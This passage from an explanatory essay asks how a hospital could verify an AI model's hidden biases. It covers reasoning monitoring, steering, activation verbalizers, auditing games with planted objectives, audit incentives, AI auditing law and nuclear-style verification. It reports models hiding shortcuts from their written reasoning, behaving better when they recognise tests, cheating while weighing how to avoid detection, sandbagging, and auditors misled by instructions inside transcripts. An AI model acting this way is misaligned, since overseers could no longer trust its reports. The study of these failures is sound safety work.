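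Written reasoning can also lose its value without tampering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

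If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, though the comparison covers only two runs.

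If a developer sees M's reasoning mention a favoured manufacturer and penalises such remarks until they stop, the hospital cannot tell whether the bias has gone or M has only stopped mentioning it. To interpret reasoning that contains no such remarks, the hospital would need to know whether training had discouraged them, so it would again face the problem of verifying how M was trained.

Models may also come to need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

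### Turning activity into words

The simplest way to use activations is to look for a direction in them. Researchers record the activations for pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a list of numbers, v. While the model runs, they can replace an activation h with

h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. This is called steering.

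Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic then steered the model by subtracting from its activations a direction associated with being tested, after which it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The ordinary tests had missed this because the model recognised them as tests. The rate in real use may differ from 8%, since steering only partly removed the awareness and may have disturbed other things too, but the result was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

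Steering works only if researchers already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, another common tool, break activations into thousands of separate features without being told what to find, but people or other models then have to interpret each feature. A method that Anthropic published in May 2026, the natural language autoencoder, produces sentences instead:

1. Researchers take an activation h from the model.
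2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns h into a short text.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making the difference between h and ĥ small.

The researchers score the result as

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores of 0.6 to 0.8, so the text fails to account for 20 to 40% of the variation in the activations.

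The text can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far.

The researchers also tested the readings. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in that text to a mouse, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The reading had therefore picked up something that affected the output. But the same text also incorrectly described the prompt as containing the phrase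 "Wearing my white jacket".

Researchers can catch that kind of invention by looking at the prompt, but they have no such record of what a model believed or intended. Instead, they check whether the readings vary as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the readings indicated Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. This supports the method in general, but any single reading could still be wrong.

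### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

Researchers can plant an objective in a model and ask others to find it, so that the right answer is known in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher grades to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal its objective. It also exploited the remaining flaws, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high grades from reward models.

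Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The experiment shows that deeper access helps auditors, but not that activations alone are enough. Anthropic later explained that interpretability tools had helped auditors win this game by leading them to the revealing training data. A hospital's auditor might not have that data, and there might be no single revealing document to find.

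Anthropic therefore tried its new method on the same planted objective, using an AI agent as the auditor and giving it no access to the training data. The agent found the objective in only 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools instead.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave four versions per behaviour and 56 models in total. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if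 any was right.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Force the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the tools in the second, third and fourth rows, another model wrote many varied prompts. Without those prompts, the tools were no better than chat.

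The best tools in AuditBench did not look inside the model. In one case, which resembles the hospital's worry about favouritism, the models were biased towards Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had them write messages as if they were users, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the versions, while none of the tools that use activations helped.

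Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty often caused models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

The investigator agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model tended to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems. The agent didn't work out what these features meant and asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

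The comparison also does not show whether outside or inside access is better in general. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Do planted objectives resemble real ones?

An auditor who can find planted objectives might still miss one that arose by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model further on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's internal activity, whereas an objective that emerged gradually over a long training run might be more spread out.

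The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others find it. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to investigate than those trained on examples of it. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group, if any, a real case would resemble.

The games are also easier than real audits because the investigators know there is something to find. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. With ten guesses each time, it might do so often.

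In other respects, the games may be harder than the real case. Researchers trained these models to resist questioning, while M might never have had such training. A real objective that shaped many of M's choices might also leave more traces than one narrow habit.

Interpretability has helped explain some problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's texts kept referring to the user as a non-native English speaker. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the data confirmed it: somebody had translated questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

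In a case closer to intent, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Anthropic reported that readings of the model's internal activity indicated it was considering how to avoid detection. If the readings were right, the model knew its behaviour was unwelcome, which a record of the cheating alone could not have shown.

Both investigations started from behaviour someone had already noticed. The hospital has no such behaviour to point to, so it would be asking the auditor to search M for any hidden aim, which is a much larger task than explaining one strange answer.

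### Finding nothing

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that the field should not promise to detect deception reliably. Current tools give a noisy and incomplete picture of a model, so researchers could conclude that it is not deceptive only if they knew they had missed nothing important. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

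A reported bias can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that M has a hidden bias. If her tools detect 58% of such biases, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If they detect 22%, the average for the hardest group, a clean result lowers it only to 8%. But if those weaker tools report a bias, and their false alarm rate is 1%, the chance rises to about 71%. The 1% is an assumption, and a higher rate would make a positive result less informative.

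Better tools would make a clean result more reassuring, but they may not rule out sabotage by the developer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a behaviour that no efficient test of a model's answers can detect and, in certain simple kinds of network, that no efficient examination of the weights can detect either. If those assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can work on every network regardless of who made it. The proof does not show that aims arising in ordinary training are undetectable, because it concerns deliberate sabotage, and its result about weights covers only networks far simpler than M.

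Nanda still thinks interpretability research is worth the investment if it makes the systems that come before superintelligence safer. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, so interpretability is no worse than the alternatives in this respect. An auditor can also combine several imperfect methods, which helps most when they fail for different reasons. Checking a model's written reasoning and checking its activations fail for partly different reasons, since a penalty that teaches the model to stop mentioning shortcuts may leave signs of them in its activations.

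### From full explanation to practical monitoring

Developers have begun to focus their research on these more modest uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms in full. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

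Lindsey thinks it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because written reasoning may become a poorer guide. The verbalizer's readings of activations can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in its text and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey also sees a growing need for interpretability in investigations after an incident, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

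Another reason to begin with investigations is that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to use on every token of a long transcript. If the hospital had one suspicious prescription, an investigator could read the activations at just the few tokens where M named the drug, change the manufacturer, and compare the two readings.

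Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI research organisation Transluce, proposes a much more general tool (Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*). He would train a separate AI system on many experiments on the model under study, so that it could answer plain questions about that model, such as whether the model has an objective it would not admit to if asked. The system would have to turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data to support its answer. In July 2026, this was still a research plan.

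A separate system would also depend less on the model under suspicion. Anthropic's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model they examine, so if M had learned to avoid mentioning a certain aim, its verbalizer might start with the same tendency. The reconstruction score might not expose this, because it does not measure whether the text is candid. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the verbalizers have produced some unflattering descriptions of their own models. Still, a reading tool built from an unrelated model would be a useful cross-check, like Wheeler's second compiler.

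## Who checks the auditors?

The hospital has no access to M's weights or training data. The developer is unlikely to hand them over, and the pharmacists could not interpret them anyway. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, examine this material and publish a conclusion, so that the hospital does not have to rely only on the developer's claims.

The audit has moved the hospital's trust from the developer to the auditor. To act on the auditor's report, the hospital has to assume, without having checked, that the auditor knew what to look for, saw the material that mattered, reported honestly, and examined the version of M that the hospital now uses.

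### Does moving trust help?

The accounting scholar Michael Power made this point about audits in general in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), after auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that audits shift trust from the people doing the work to the people inspecting it, whose work is also hard for outsiders to judge. He added that auditors often inspect an organisation's system for controlling its work rather than the work itself. They might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for recording drug errors without finding out how many errors it makes. The organisation can then keep excellent paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, or reshape its work to suit the paperwork.

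Onora O'Neill said in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that "at some point we just have to trust." She argued that even elaborate measures to stop people betraying trust must in the end rest on trust, and that there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians.

She still thought that audits could help people decide whom to trust. In her lecture at Gresham College, she compared them to the brand names and guarantees that shoppers can judge even if they know little about computers. An audit can provide the same kind of indirect evidence about an institution. It can also give managers a reason to behave well, because a bad report has consequences. But she thought many systems of accountability did neither. Polls had generally shown public trust falling over the decades in which checks on institutions increased. Box-ticking can also distract staff from their main task: "People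 are watching the boxes and not the patient."

Power's argument shows that the hospital must still trust somebody after an audit, but that trust may be better placed than before. The developer knows more about M than anyone else, but it has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. An auditor may have less at stake, and the hospital can find out who pays an auditor far more easily than whether M has a hidden bias. One audit can also serve thousands of customers who could not afford the work individually. The improvement depends on how much the auditor checks for itself and whom it needs to please.

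### Four levels of assurance

Two reports may reach the same favourable conclusion even though one auditor spent a year inside the company and the other spent three weeks sending questions to its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to make these differences clear. Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI, now heads a non-profit institute that promotes such audits.

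| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
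| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
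| 4. Very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, physical tests of chips, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, as far as the tools can reveal it | New methods of evasion; compromised chip supplies; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor still assumes. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers are getting the model they examined. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. At level 3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The assumption about auditors is Buterin's 1 of N.

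A company that wants to deceive a level 1 auditor could do what Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how to make AI evaluations deception-proof, which they call the "Volkswagen problem". Levels 3 and 4 are largely attempts to solve this problem.

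However, nobody can yet buy an audit at either of the top two levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that these levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but might become so during 2027 if large investments began soon. They judged that level 1 was achievable and that level 2 would be by mid-2026. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

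Even level 4 has limits: "No verification regime provides absolute guarantees." This statement is a better guide than the summary's stronger claim that auditors at this level can rule out significant deception by the company. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the table's last row, since a company that had found a new method of evasion could still deceive the auditors.

The levels also measure protection against deception by the company, not by the model. An auditor with unrestricted access to the developer's offices would still have to judge M's values using tests that M might recognise and interpretability tools that might miss something. The developer could be completely open about M and still not know what M's values are.

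Even a correct audit can mislead a customer who reads too much into it. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models, with different filters, instructions and tools for different customers. The auditor may have examined the best-behaved version, or the customer's version before somebody relaxed a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to examine the whole company and to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. If the model or its settings change in a way that matters, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody has reviewed the change.

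### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best experiment on auditors' incentives involved pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the state regulator.

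The system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, and the price was often less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

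The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random to follow new rules (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study):

1. The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
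3. An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed its reports to be.

Towards the end of the experiment, the agencies also made surprise visits to a sample of the factories under the old rules. There, 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, many with readings just under it. Under the new rules, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

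Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An audit firm's general reputation may matter less to a customer than the terms of the particular audit.

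The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest does carry over, because AI developers often choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want payment not to depend on the result, but accept that this is not enough, since an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and that no audit firm depend heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor of frontier AI (the most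 advanced models) might struggle to stay below that because so few companies build it.

These rules are sensible, but so were Gujarat's before the experiment, and false reports were still common there. The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. For example, developers could pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors.

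Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and there are few in AI. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Most people with that expertise work or have worked for the developers, and many own shares in them. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

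Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second agency could measure the same pollutant at the same place, but no instrument measures M's values, and two honest auditors could disagree about them. A second team can still repeat some parts of an AI audit. It can rerun a test, recount the chips, or recheck whether the company followed its own procedure before releasing a model.

For the rest, an oversight body could test an auditor on a case where it already knew the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The oversight body could give an auditor a copy of M with a planted bias, as researchers have done in experiments, without revealing that it was a trial. An auditor who reported nothing would be either careless or unable to find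 such a bias, and the hospital would want to know either way. The body would have to stop the developer from warning the auditor. Even then, a good result would be limited evidence, because a planted bias may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

Random checks also deter auditors less when they report few results, just as random replay usually misses a single false training step. If each result has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten pollution readings has about an 11% chance of avoiding every check, while an AI auditor who falsifies a single yearly verdict has an 80% chance.

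Finally, the factories in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. An honest audit of an AI company would achieve less if nobody had the power or will to respond to it.

### The White House accord

The main American commitment to auditing AI companies is voluntary. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

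1. internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks the controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

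In the third layer, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Power described this kind of audit, in which the auditor examines a system of control that the company designed for itself. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as designed.

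The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by that same day. The auditors could start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

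The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks.

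Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if the rules required accreditation. This is a reason for caution about her remedies, which include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, but it gives little reason to doubt her description of the gap, which anyone can check by reading two pages. Her proposal that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting work would also apply to her own firm.

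### Close enough to see, far enough to criticise

An auditor needs to work closely with a company to learn much about it, but working closely can make it harder to criticize the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

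Krywko reports objections from two specialists. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since nobody can use a million files. But he thinks that evaluators who have a desk and a badge and join the staff for drinks on Friday nights will come to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

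They also worry about redaction. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Some redaction is reasonable, because a report that explained how to steal M's weights would do harm. But if the company decides what counts as proprietary, readers cannot tell whether it has followed the rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an arbitrator settle disputes about redaction, and that the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report.

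An auditor also needs a way to respond when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without good reason. Otherwise, a company could improve its report by hiding the worst evidence.

### State laws

Some American states have begun to make auditing a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the approach of California's SB 53, which passed in 2025. The law lets AI companies design their own ways of managing risk, but requires them to disclose evidence about these and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It does not require an outside audit. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Ziosi concludes that California still needs more people and organisations able to assess AI.

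That supply is so small that keeping auditors independent is a practical problem. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Other laws passed in 2026 deal with auditors directly. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes measures in three states:

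| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on publishing results |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
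| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing auditors |

Illinois has gone furthest, since its law requires developers to be audited. California's register will let the state control who may call themselves an auditor. But registering auditors does not by itself change who chooses and pays them, and the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat were also certified.

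The Transparency Coalition finds reassurance in financial auditing, where one case of fraud can destroy a firm. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its losses. The threat of ruin gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, but it did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts, and the firm's collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors.

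After Enron, the US created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies, investigates failures and can fine them or stop them from working. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to examine audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. The law that created the US board did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator had supported the idea.

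An oversight body for AI would need its own overseers, who would need overseers in turn. The body would still make cheating harder, because a developer with something to hide would have to deceive both the auditor and the inspectors who might later reopen the auditor's files.

### Can AI systems do the auditing?

AI could ease the shortage of auditors. A model can read the million documents that would be too many for Chiodo's human team, and it does not socialise with the people it audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could analyse material too sensitive to show outsiders and report only their conclusions. They also expect automation to lower some costs. Researchers already use models to question other models and flag suspicious passages in transcripts.

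An AI auditor could also hide that it is an auditor. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that models given the same tasks responded differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Krywko quotes Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt as saying that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. An AI auditor could pose as thousands of different doctors and compare M's answers to them with its answers to a known evaluator.

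The main danger is that the auditor has the same faults as the model it checks. Suppose that each of two auditors misses 20% of faults. If they miss faults independently, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that 10% of faults fall in a blind spot that both auditors share, and that each misses one in nine of the others, so that each still misses 20% overall. Together they will miss

10% + 90% × (1/9)² ≈ 11%.

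Adding more auditors with the same blind spot barely helps. Ten independent auditors would all miss about one fault in ten million, but ten with this blind spot would still all miss 10% of faults.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's output. Models can also be biased when they judge their own work. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models asked to compare summaries tended to favour the ones they had written, although human judges rated the summaries equally good. If M's developer used another copy of M as the auditor, the copy might find M's reasoning convincing for the same reasons M did.

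An AI auditor also has to read what M writes, and that text could mislead it. A long transcript might contain an instruction to ignore a problem, or an excuse that makes a poor decision sound reasonable. People can fall for a good excuse too, but many copies of one AI auditor might all fall for the same one.

Auditing M with another company's model would remove some of these shared faults, but the hospital would then be trusting that company, which may compete with M's developer. A competitor has a useful motive to find faults in M, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them and to learn the developer's secrets. A public body could avoid this conflict of interest by running the audit itself with models from several companies, in an environment that lets only the conclusions out.

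The lessons from Gujarat also apply to AI auditors, and in one respect they are easier to apply. People could recheck a random sample of an AI auditor's conclusions. An oversight body could also repeatedly test several AI auditors on the same set of models with planted faults, and count how many faults each one missed and how many they all missed. The second number would show how much protection the extra auditors added, at least against the kinds of fault someone had thought to plant.

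## Can rivals verify each other without trusting the same party?

The hospital and the developer can look for an auditor both accept, but two rival states may not find one. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Neither would accept an auditor from the other's side or let foreign inspectors copy its models' weights. Each would also suspect any complex chip the other could have tampered with.

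This case has attracted more attention since July 2026, when employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by July 30, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that a collective slowdown would need a way to verify that everyone was keeping to it.

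### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent. Treaties between the US and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could check those limits by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering stored warheads would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish a real warhead in a container from a fake. Radiation measurements can tell them apart, but they also reveal the warhead's design, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

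One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures a weapon's radiation, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged the light. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides. The main obstacle was the electronics, which could contain a hidden switch.

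Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor dates from the 1970s. The processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit. Its designers are also unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat warhead inspections, because nobody had planned those inspections yet.

Another approach never records the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number.

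1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals match, he accepts that the bags did too.

Bob learns almost nothing about the bags, because he does not know how many marbles were already in the last two buckets. If the bags differ, Alice can cheat only by rigging one pair to make up the difference and hoping that Bob leaves that pair until last. She has a 1 in 10 chance of getting away with this once, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it three times in a row.

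In a real inspection, neutron detectors would take the place of the buckets. The host would load two detectors with the same secret random count, r. One would then measure a reference warhead, adding T to its count, and the other would measure the object under inspection, adding N. The inspector would see both totals and subtract them:

(r + N) − (r + T) = N − T.

The counters wrap around to zero, like a car's mileage counter, so each total looks random. If the objects are identical, the subtraction leaves only statistical noise. In simulations, the method clearly detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The three researchers published a fuller version in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then demonstrated the idea in an experiment using detectors with no electronics, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge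 object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

The inspector still has to know that the reference warhead is genuine. Kütt and Glaser suggest taking one from a randomly chosen deployed weapon while inspectors watch. That would be convincing unless the host had put fake warheads on its own deployed missiles.

Verifying AI is harder in one respect, because the inspector has to find out what thousands of chips have been doing for months, not just compare two objects.

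### Recording what a data centre does

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, describes a way to monitor a data centre without needing a chip that both rival states trust. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to agree to halt or limit AI development.

Each state relies on simple hardware it made itself. The two sides share only parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters. A basic splitter consists of glass fibres fused so that light entering one leaves through two. An inspector can check it with a microscope.

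If China owned the data centre and the US were checking it, the system would work as follows:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that the AI chips can communicate with the outside world only through certain cables.
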